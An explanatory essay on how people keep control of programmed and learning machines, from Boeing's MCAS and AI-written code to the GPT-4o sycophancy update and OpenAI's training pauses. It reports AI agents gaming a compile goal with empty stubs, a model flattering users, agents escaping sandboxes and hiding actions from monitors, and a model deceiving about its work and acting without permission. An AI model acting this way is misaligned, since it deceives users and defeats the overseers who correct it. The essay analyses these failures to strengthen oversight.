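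Companies could provide some of the evidence sooner by publishing the same four times for every serious incident, including those they caught early. The public record of the Hugging Face attack gives the dates when it began and ended and when OpenAI traced it to its own agents. It would be more useful to know when the first warning sign appeared in the logs and whether anyone was supposed to be watching them.

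## Programming: does control of the program give control of the machine?

When nobody acts on a machine while it runs, people control it only through what they fixed beforehand. The case for setting limits in advance therefore depends on the assumption that whoever controls the program controls the machine. That assumption can be wrong even if people wrote every rule, because the rules may not suit the situation the machine meets. It can also be wrong when a machine wrote the program and nobody knows exactly what is in it.

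### Three ways to program

A library wants to email people whose books are late. The librarian could write every rule herself: send an email when a book is three days late, unless the borrower has been emailed in the past week. The software then does only that.

She could instead state a goal, which is one of Miller's methods of delegating. For example, she could tell the software to get back as many late books as possible without emailing any borrower more than twice a month. The software then works out whom to email and when. It might never email people who usually return their books a day or two late, because they would do so without a reminder. The librarian didn't write that rule and may not know that the software follows it.

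Or she could ask a coding agent for "a program that reminds people about late books". The agent's rules would be as definite as hers, but the agent would choose them. Her request doesn't specify how late a book must be, whether days when the library is closed count, or what happens if a borrower has no email address. She will learn what the agent decided only if she reads the code or tries out the program.

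| | What the librarian decides | What she leaves to the machine | What she can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes every rule | When each email goes out | Carrying out the rules | The rules |
| She states a goal | What counts as success, and the limit on emails | Whom to email, and when | The goal, the limit and some trial runs |
| An agent writes the program | The request, and whether to accept the result | Every detail the request leaves out | The code, if she can read it, and its behaviour in tests |

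Books left in the night box stay "on loan" in the database until someone scans them, so all three programs could send reminders to people who have already returned their books. In the control loop u = π(y), the librarian may have complete control of the rule π, but the action u also depends on the measurement y.

### MCAS

A false measurement contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when it was already at a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this.

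The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the rules MCAS followed. If the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, a horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again after five seconds. These rules were short, and MCAS never learned or changed them.

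On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that MCAS was vulnerable to a false reading because it relied on a single sensor. Lowering the nose should have brought the reading below the threshold, but the error was so large that the reading stayed above it, so MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, though not fully towards the end, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 led to the deaths of 157 people. Both aircraft had a second sensor, so a rule that switched MCAS off when the two readings disagreed would have stopped it from acting on the false one.

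Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with unintended activation. Its safety assessment assumed that they would easily recognise the problem and act immediately. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the assumed response time was three seconds, in line with guidance from the US aviation regulator, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

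Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one clear problem, while the crews on the real flights also had a control column shaking to warn of a stall and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

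The pilots also lacked information. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes the head of the Indonesian investigation, who said that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training covered MCAS. In the US, the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* accuses Boeing of planning to downplay MCAS and records that the company rejected the idea of an indicator light. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. Their captain used two switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor, and they flew on by hand and landed safely. But the aircraft's log lacked details of what had happened, an omission the investigators listed among nine contributing factors.

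Four months later, the Ethiopian flight crashed even though its pilots knew about the switches. They discussed and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the motor seems to have been reconnected, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The F-16's ground-collision system shows that fixed rules can work very well even when they take control from the pilot. Boeing's control of the program failed because it depended on assumptions about a sensor and two pilots, and the program did not check those assumptions.

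### Who writes the code now

Boeing's engineers could read all the rules of MCAS, but programmers increasingly approve code that they didn't write. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Pichai (2026) says in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75% of Google's new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the share was 25% in 2024.

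These are the companies' own counts, and both companies sell coding tools. Anthropic counts the lines going into its products that it can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include files generated by other software, so people write less than 20%. Pichai, Google's chief executive, doesn't explain how Google counts. A line from an autocomplete suggestion that an engineer accepted might count the same as one from an agent that wrote a whole program.

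Requiring engineers to approve code puts an approval gate on programming, but their review takes time. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At the old reading speed, reviewing that code would take eight times as long. Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. The company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two thirds would still have reached users. Some of Anthropic's code also helps to train its next models, so a fault there could affect what those models learn.

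### One engineer and a million lines

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he supervised the writing of a program too long for him to read. He created Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Over 11 days in May 2026, agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The change added just over a million lines. To read them all in that time, he would have had to cover 3,800 lines an hour, day and night.

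He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and another made corrections. The reviewers had instructions to assume the code was wrong and didn't receive the writer's reasoning.

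When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. For example, he wanted every part of the program to compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working form. The agents met this literal goal by replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins that did nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

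Bun already had tests that make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner merged the new code after it passed every test on six platforms and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped any. He also compared much of the old and new code himself. On the grid, he was on the loop while the agents wrote the code and in the loop when he decided whether to accept it.

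The new version introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, an agent had set a storage size to 64, with a comment saying the value was temporary. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit. A person reading that line might well have questioned it, but neither the machine reviewers nor the tests caught it in time.

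The new version also fixes 128 bugs. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the new version. Still, Sumner was using his employer's product, and he could count only the faults people had found by July. He also had advantages that someone who asks an agent for an entirely new program lacks. The old program showed what the new one should do, the tests already existed, and he had written the original himself.

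### What merge and revert rates show

Most programming consists of smaller changes. A developer submits each one as a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

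Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and that changes across the company account for the rest of the increase. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about how much, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

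There were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change also fell a little. If the company had started merging many changes so bad that engineers had to undo them quickly, the revert rate should have risen, so these figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

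They are weak evidence that review still works. The revert rate depends both on how many changes are faulty and on how many faults somebody finds and undoes:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those that somebody reverts

If 2% of changes are faulty and engineers revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. If 4% are faulty and engineers revert a quarter, the rate is still 1%, but 30 faulty changes remain in every thousand instead of 10. This could happen if fewer people read the code. Flat rates would also fit a company whose human reviewers had never caught many faults, or one whose automated reviewers now catch the same faults. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss faults that take longer to appear.

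The merge rate is even less informative, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a high one. It also depends on who submitted the change. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes had the most influence on whether a change was merged, for both human and AI code.

Many changes to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, also have no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, although a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. In the 224 organisations that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers, including many AI developers, people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes about 8 percentage points less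 often than other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it had more to do with who submitted the changes than with the use of AI.

People who do review AI code don't necessarily rush. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same author, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on the work of four out of five agents, but faster merging.

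All these figures come from ordinary work, where nobody knows how many faults there were to find. A controlled experiment can plant faults and count how many reviewers catch. One controlled experiment on AI-assisted code, cited by He and colleagues, found that other developers could extend the code without extra difficulty, but it tested maintenance rather than fault-finding. The closest evidence is Anthropic's test of approval requests, in which people let most of the planted commands through. Automation bias may affect code reviewers too, but they can see the whole change and usually have longer to read it, so they might do considerably better.

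### Tests, specifications and proofs

A person who no longer reads the code can still decide what it has to achieve. One way is to write tests, each of which sets the required result for a single case. The librarian could write a test, without understanding the code, to check that a book due on Monday and returned on Tuesday leads to no email on Thursday.

Passing many tests doesn't rule out rare failures. A practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, who works on driver-assistance software, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure. That would take ten thousand cars, driving day and night, over three years, and a change to the software could make the results out of date.

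Tests also give a person less control if the agent writes them. If the agent has taken "late" to mean one day late, its program and its tests will probably contain the same mistake. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at open-source projects that merge some changes without review. These projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. The paper suggests that projects are reviewing what seems riskiest. A weak test does no direct harm, but it can let faults through in every later change that relies on it.

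A specification states what must be true in all cases, such as "no borrower receives an email about a book that the database lists as returned". A formal proof shows that the program meets the specification for every possible input, using logical steps that a computer can check. If the checking software is sound, the librarian doesn't have to read the program or trust the agent that wrote it.

She still has to read the specification carefully. A program that never sends email would meet the specification above, so she needs to add that every borrower with a book three days late receives a reminder. Books left in the night box would still cause false reminders, because the proof covers the database and not the books themselves. Engineers could likewise have proved that MCAS never lowered the nose unless a sensor reading passed the threshold, and MCAS met that condition on both flights that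 crashed.

Proofs can still reduce what a person has to check. Rust's compiler does something similar on a small scale, because it rejects ordinary code that might use memory after releasing it, a common cause of Bun's earlier crashes. Programmers must mark any code that bypasses these checks as "unsafe". About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines are marked this way, so an engineer worried about memory faults knows where to start reading. But the compiler accepted the temporary value of 64, because the code was valid and only the number was wrong.

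### Testing whether people are still in control

The company that He and colleagues studied could find out with little extra effort what its human reviewers contribute, because it already merges about a third of its pull requests without human review. If it chose at random which low-risk changes skip review, it could compare the faults that later appeared in reviewed and unreviewed changes. Suppose 2% of reviewed changes and 3% of unreviewed ones cause trouble within a year. With about 3,800 changes in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It averages about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough changes within a few months, although it would have to wait a year for the results.

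This trial would miss faults that appear only in rare conditions, such as when a sensor fails. To find those, engineers would have to disable the sensor in a simulator that sounds all the real alarms, with operators who don't know what is coming. Beforehand, the people responsible for the program should write down what they expect the machine and its operators to do. Some of them would have read the code, and others would have used only the specification and the tests. If both groups predicted the outcome equally well, people could stop reading the code without losing much control. If neither group could predict it, reading the code would not have given them control either.

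## Learning: who controls how the machine changes?

The engineers who wrote MCAS could read every rule it followed. A learned rule usually exists only as millions or billions of numbers in a neural network, and engineers can't yet predict from those numbers everything the machine will do. People therefore control learning mostly from outside, by choosing what the machine learns from, judging its results, and deciding when a changed version goes into use.

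### Labels and demonstrations

People have the most control when they supply the right answer for every example. To train the harbour boat's camera software, the supplier's staff mark thousands of pictures "vessel" or "debris", and the software adjusts its numbers until its answers mostly match theirs. They can teach piloting in a similar way. A surveyor steers the boat, and the software learns to reproduce her rudder movements from what the sensors recorded at the time.

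Even then, people control the examples but not the rule the software learns from them. If nearly all the kayaks in the pictures are red, the software may learn to recognise vessels by their red colour and classify a green kayak as debris.

Labelling is also slow. At five seconds a picture, 100,000 pictures take 139 hours. Active learning reduces the work: the software selects the cases it classifies with the least confidence, and people label only those. Suppose 1,000 floating objects differ only in length, and everything above some unknown length is a vessel. The software selects the object of middle length, and a person's label for it settles half of the objects. The software then selects the middle one of those still in doubt, and so on. Ten labels are enough to sort all 1,000, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten labels for randomly chosen objects would leave about 170 in doubt on average.

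The person still provides every label, but the software now chooses which pictures she labels. It sends her a picture if it calculates a 52% chance that the object is a vessel. It doesn't send her a picture of a kayak if it calculates only a 3% chance, although that is the picture she most needs to see. Adding some randomly chosen pictures to her queue would expose some of these mistakes, but she would have more pictures to label.

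### Correcting the states the machine reaches

Demonstrations leave a different gap, because a good surveyor keeps the boat on its line and so records few examples of how to return after drifting off. Suppose the trained software makes a mistake in 1% of its steps. It will be off course for about 1 step in 100 if it recovers at once each time, but for an average of 37 of the first 100 steps if it never recovers because nobody showed it how.

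Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It is a form of interactive imitation:

1. Train the software on a person's demonstrations.
2. Let the software pilot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the person say what the right action would have been in each situation.
4. Add these answers to the earlier examples, retrain the software, and repeat from step 2.

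The person corrects the machine in the situations it reaches, including those that a competent pilot would have avoided. Her answers are as authoritative as before, but the machine's mistakes determine which situations she has to judge. Somebody also has to let a half-trained machine make those mistakes, which is safer in a simulator than in a busy harbour. Giving the right rudder angle for a recording is also difficult, because she can't feel the boat respond.

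### Learning from preferences

Often nobody can demonstrate the right answer, but people can still tell which of two attempts is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train the robot.

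The choices train a second piece of software, the reward model, which gives every attempt a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 point more, it is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and if A scores 3 points more, it is about 95%. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

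A few judgements can govern many cases in this way. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers that differ only in that one includes a compliment, and they prefer the answer with the compliment 73 times. The scores fit these choices best if a compliment is worth 1 point. In another 100 pairs, one answer gets a fact right and the other gets it wrong. The raters can't always tell which is correct and pick the right one 69 times, so a correct fact is worth 0.8 points.

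Nobody has compared a wrong answer that includes a compliment with a correct one that doesn't, but the reward model already ranks them. The flattering answer scores 1 and the correct one 0.8, so the model predicts that 55% of people would prefer the flattery. That ranking then applies to millions of conversations. It isn't even a secure result, since with only 100 comparisons a compliment's value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.45 points. Another hundred pairs might have reversed the order. (Real reward models are neural networks, which don't add up separate points as neatly as this.)

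Training can make a chatbot favour an answer much more strongly than people do. Developers commonly penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting version, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot was originally equally likely to give either answer, training ideally leads it to give the flattering one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2/β)). With β = 0.1, that is 88%, although only 55% of people were assumed to prefer it.

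### Feedback from another AI

A person would need about 830 hours to make 100,000 comparisons at 30 seconds each, and an AI model can make them much faster. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better. The reward model is then trained on those judgements. In the original work, people still made the comparisons about helpfulness, while the AI made those about harm.

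The people who wrote the principles have done some programming, but they are out of the loop for individual judgements unless they check a sample. A short principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves many decisions to the judging model. If that model favours confident answers, the chatbot trained on its judgements probably will too, and a second AI trained on similar data may not detect the problem. Developers can mix in pairs that people have already judged and measure how often the AI's choices match, although agreement on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones.

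Learning during operation can remove even this much control. The harbour boat that retrained itself each night used its own classifications as the correct answers, so the retraining reinforced its errors. A video site's recommender learns from people's clicks, but someone who clicks on a video of a car crash isn't deciding what other viewers should see.

*Humanwashing* describes systems that people correct interactively as far from ready for consequential use. Yet by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using a chatbot trained partly on their feedback. Its developer collected the feedback and applied it in occasional updates that had to pass checks before release, instead of letting the chatbot learn from each conversation.

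### The update that flattered

ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added these marks to the reward signals used to train GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on the 28th because the model had become sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

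Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an invented example, the main signal gives a flattering answer −1 and users' ratings give it +2. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the total is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and training discourages flattery. If the main signal's weight falls to 60% and both scores stay the same, the total is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training encourages flattery.

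This was a gated update, with several checks before release. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who talked to it reported that it "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague concern against good results from the other checks, and it released the update.

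The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, and the update had just trained the model on the same kind of marks. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may enjoy hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant and only find out months later that the plan is bad.

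The fault was foreseeable. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from those it wanted. OpenAI had written down the right goal, but neither its reward signals nor its tests measured it well enough.

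OpenAI did have a good way to reverse the change. It noticed the problem within two days of the full release, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night, and took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. The port with the self-training boat had no recent approved version to restore. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. The second promise matters more, because tests for sycophancy won't catch other problems.

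### Frozen models, gates, sites and fleets

A frozen model doesn't change after its developer puts it into use. Engineers can test the exact version that will run, but its mistakes remain. It can also become outdated if the world changes, for example if a harbour fills up with paddleboards and the software has never processed one.

Gated updates let the machine improve in steps, and engineers can keep the old version if a new one fails. Regulators can also take part. For example, the rules for some medical devices let a manufacturer get planned changes approved in advance.

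With on-site learning, a machine changes through its own experience in one place. A hospital robot might learn which corridor is crowded at noon, something no central developer would know. In fleet learning, machines pool their experience, which lets them learn about rare events much sooner but can also spread one robot's wrong lesson to all the others. An event that one robot encounters every ten years will happen to some robot in a fleet of 200 about every 18 days.

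Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, would make a robot's permitted autonomy depend on how it learns. They published the proposal in September for Wybe Labs, a robotics company, and it has not yet gone through peer review. Its scale runs from A0, in which a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, full autonomy without supervision or limits, for which they offer no route to approval at all. The caps for learning are:

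| Learning mode | What can change the robot | Highest autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | A4, limited high autonomy |
| Gated updates | Numbered releases, each tested to check that it hasn't made the robot worse | A4, limited high autonomy |
| On-site learning | The robot's experience at one site | A3, conditional autonomy |
| Fleet learning | The experience of many robots | A2, supervised task autonomy, unless each site has its own gate |

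France's Defence Ethics Committee rejects weapons that change their own rules, but Eide and Holt allow a robot to learn on the job if it is supervised more closely. They reason that a certificate describes the robot the examiners tested, and that a robot that learns on site may be substantially different after 90 days.

Each permission also covers one robot, one kind of task and one site, so a robot allowed to deliver meals by itself in one care home isn't automatically allowed to do so in another, or in somebody's house. A robot that physically helps people can't go above A2, however it learns.

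The robot gains autonomy only by meeting set requirements. In the worked example, a care-home robot that delivers meals and receives only gated updates starts at A2. To reach A3, it needs at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and no unresolved near-misses or injuries. It must also comply at least 98% of the time with a fixed routine for dealing with trouble: secure anything it is holding, announce its status, withdraw, notify the responsible person, and wait. If its performance later falls below the required standard, it automatically loses a level.

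Eide and Holt say these numbers are proposals and that they haven't tested whether they are optimal. Meeting the intervention limit over 400 hours is weak evidence of safety, because the limit allows only one intervention in that time. If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs them at twice the limit's rate has a 41% chance of passing, and one that needs them at four times the rate has a 9% chance. A robot that needs them at exactly the limit's rate has a 26% chance of failing.

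A robot that learns on site makes this problem worse because it keeps changing while it builds up its 400 hours, which takes 50 days at eight hours a day. The first weeks of its record therefore describe how it behaved before later changes. The A3 cap deals with some of this risk, but qualifying for A3 still relies on those early hours.

The caps wouldn't have protected the kayakers either. A machine that learns on site may go up to A3, and the harbour boat works under constant supervision, which is roughly A2, so the rules would have allowed switching on the nightly retraining. The incident rules might have worked better, since a near-miss automatically suspends the permission, but only if someone recognised that passing 6 metres from a kayaker was a near-miss and reported it.

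The most important assumption in the table is that a robot with gated updates should have as much autonomy as a frozen one. That is reasonable if the gate reliably catches bad changes, but the GPT-4o update passed its gate. A gate can also let through a slow decline. Suppose each release must be no more than 1% worse than the one before. After twenty releases, each 1% worse than the last, the robot would be about 18% worse than the version the examiners approved. Also comparing each candidate with that original version would catch this decline with little extra work.

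### AI that does AI research

In all these arrangements, a person could still have designed the learning process, but AI companies have begun to delegate that too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers, AI systems that study how to make other AI systems behave as people intend. A good one could ease a shortage of human researchers. But if it devises a new training method with a hidden flaw, the flaw will affect every model trained with that method, whereas a bad label affects one example.

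Suppose a company lets an AI system lead a quarter of its research while people supervise. On the grid, those people have moved from doing the research to being on the loop. But we can't tell from that share who makes the important decisions. The system could lead most of the experiments while a person still chooses what the next model learns from, or it could lead very few but choose the reward signal.

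OpenAI has argued for a limit on this kind of delegation. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a September 2026 blog post in which the company says that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. The company also warns that people could lose practical control if AI does more of the research than they can follow. This could happen without anyone choosing it. If people review every proposal, but the number of proposals doubles each year while their total reviewing time stays the same, an hour's review shrinks to under four minutes within four years.

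### Stopping a training run

A check before release protects users from a bad version, but not people the machine can reach while it is still learning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test, not on sale. OpenAI then had to decide how much training to allow.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI added. Software inspects a model's activity as the model produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and its staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under these targets, an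 agent could carry on for up to an hour before anyone paused it. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, even when nobody intervenes.

On 20 September an agent in a training run used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused the training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

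OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, but outsiders were less able to confirm this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the safety research group Redwood Research had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

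The pause shows that people could stop the learning when they knew something was wrong. OpenAI lost time while its competitors could carry on, so the pause is also a better test of the company's willingness to stop than a written promise would be. However, stopping within days is little help against harm that takes minutes. The company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

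### A safety case before training continues

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). It treats a full safety case as something to work towards.

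The documents would cover how the run avoids teaching bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. One common way to teach a model bad behaviour is to reward it for exploiting a fault in a test, so OpenAI wants people and agents to check the training tasks for such faults. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes another precaution, which is to keep the automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model might learn to leave out incriminating steps, and the monitors would have less evidence. Developers should also store the agents' records in a form that nobody can alter.

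*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of who decides whether a training run goes ahead. Someone other than the author of the case for the run looks for holes in it and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

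On the grid, this puts people in the loop of learning when a run starts or continues. During the run, the software repeatedly changes its own numbers without anyone approving each change, so people are only on the loop. The automatic pause improves on the August rule because it works even if the person on call is asleep. It helps less if she acknowledges the alert and then takes two hours to work out what it means.

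A safety case for training is also harder to write than one for an aircraft. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An aircraft's engineers can make that argument about a finished design, but a training run changes the system the argument is about. A case written on Monday may be wrong by Friday because the model has learned to get around a barrier. The reviewers would need to set thresholds at which the evidence no longer holds, such as a certain score on a hacking test, and pause the run there until someone has updated the case.

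In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that veto power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even when the barriers hold, which is a good suggestion because blocked attempts are more common than successful ones and give earlier warning.

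Everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants the model. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it resumed training three days later. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider set of gates, with a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before the model reaches the public. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access.

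InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports another proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Every developer would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models cross set levels of capability. For the first level, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. They leave open who would enforce the levels. OpenAI's preferred measure of capability is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which is hard to compare between companies. It also misses some improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could cross a level without detecting it by this measure.

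### Would gated updates be enough?

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI had tests for these faults. The cancellation is evidence that the company will act on a bad result, but not that its tests would reveal faults they weren't designed to measure.

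Two months earlier, employees using an OpenAI model built for long tasks had encountered such failures, which the company's existing tests had not captured, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused their access and built new tests from the failures. Limited use before a wider release is therefore a useful second check, if the people using the model can spot the failure and it does no serious harm during that use.

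A direct test of a gate would use updates with known faults. An outside organisation could train several versions of a model to misbehave in specific ways and submit them alongside genuine candidates, without telling the reviewers which are which. Some of the faulty versions should flatter users, some should misclassify a rare object, and some should have faults that none of the developer's tests measure, since those are the ones in dispute. The gate would have to catch 59 out of 59 faulty versions to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such updates.

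Waiting for natural cases would take too long. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so even if every one had been faulty, the company would have needed 12 years to collect 59. The planted versions never have to reach users, so a company could review several a month, although doing this properly would take a lot of its best testers' time.

Passing that test still wouldn't show how updates behave after release. To find out, the developer could leave a random 5% of its users on the old version for six months and compare how the two groups fare. The comparison needs a measure that the training didn't use, since relying on thumbs-up ratings would repeat the mistake of April 2025. For a chatbot, independent experts could judge whether its advice in a sample of conversations was sound, without knowing which version gave it.

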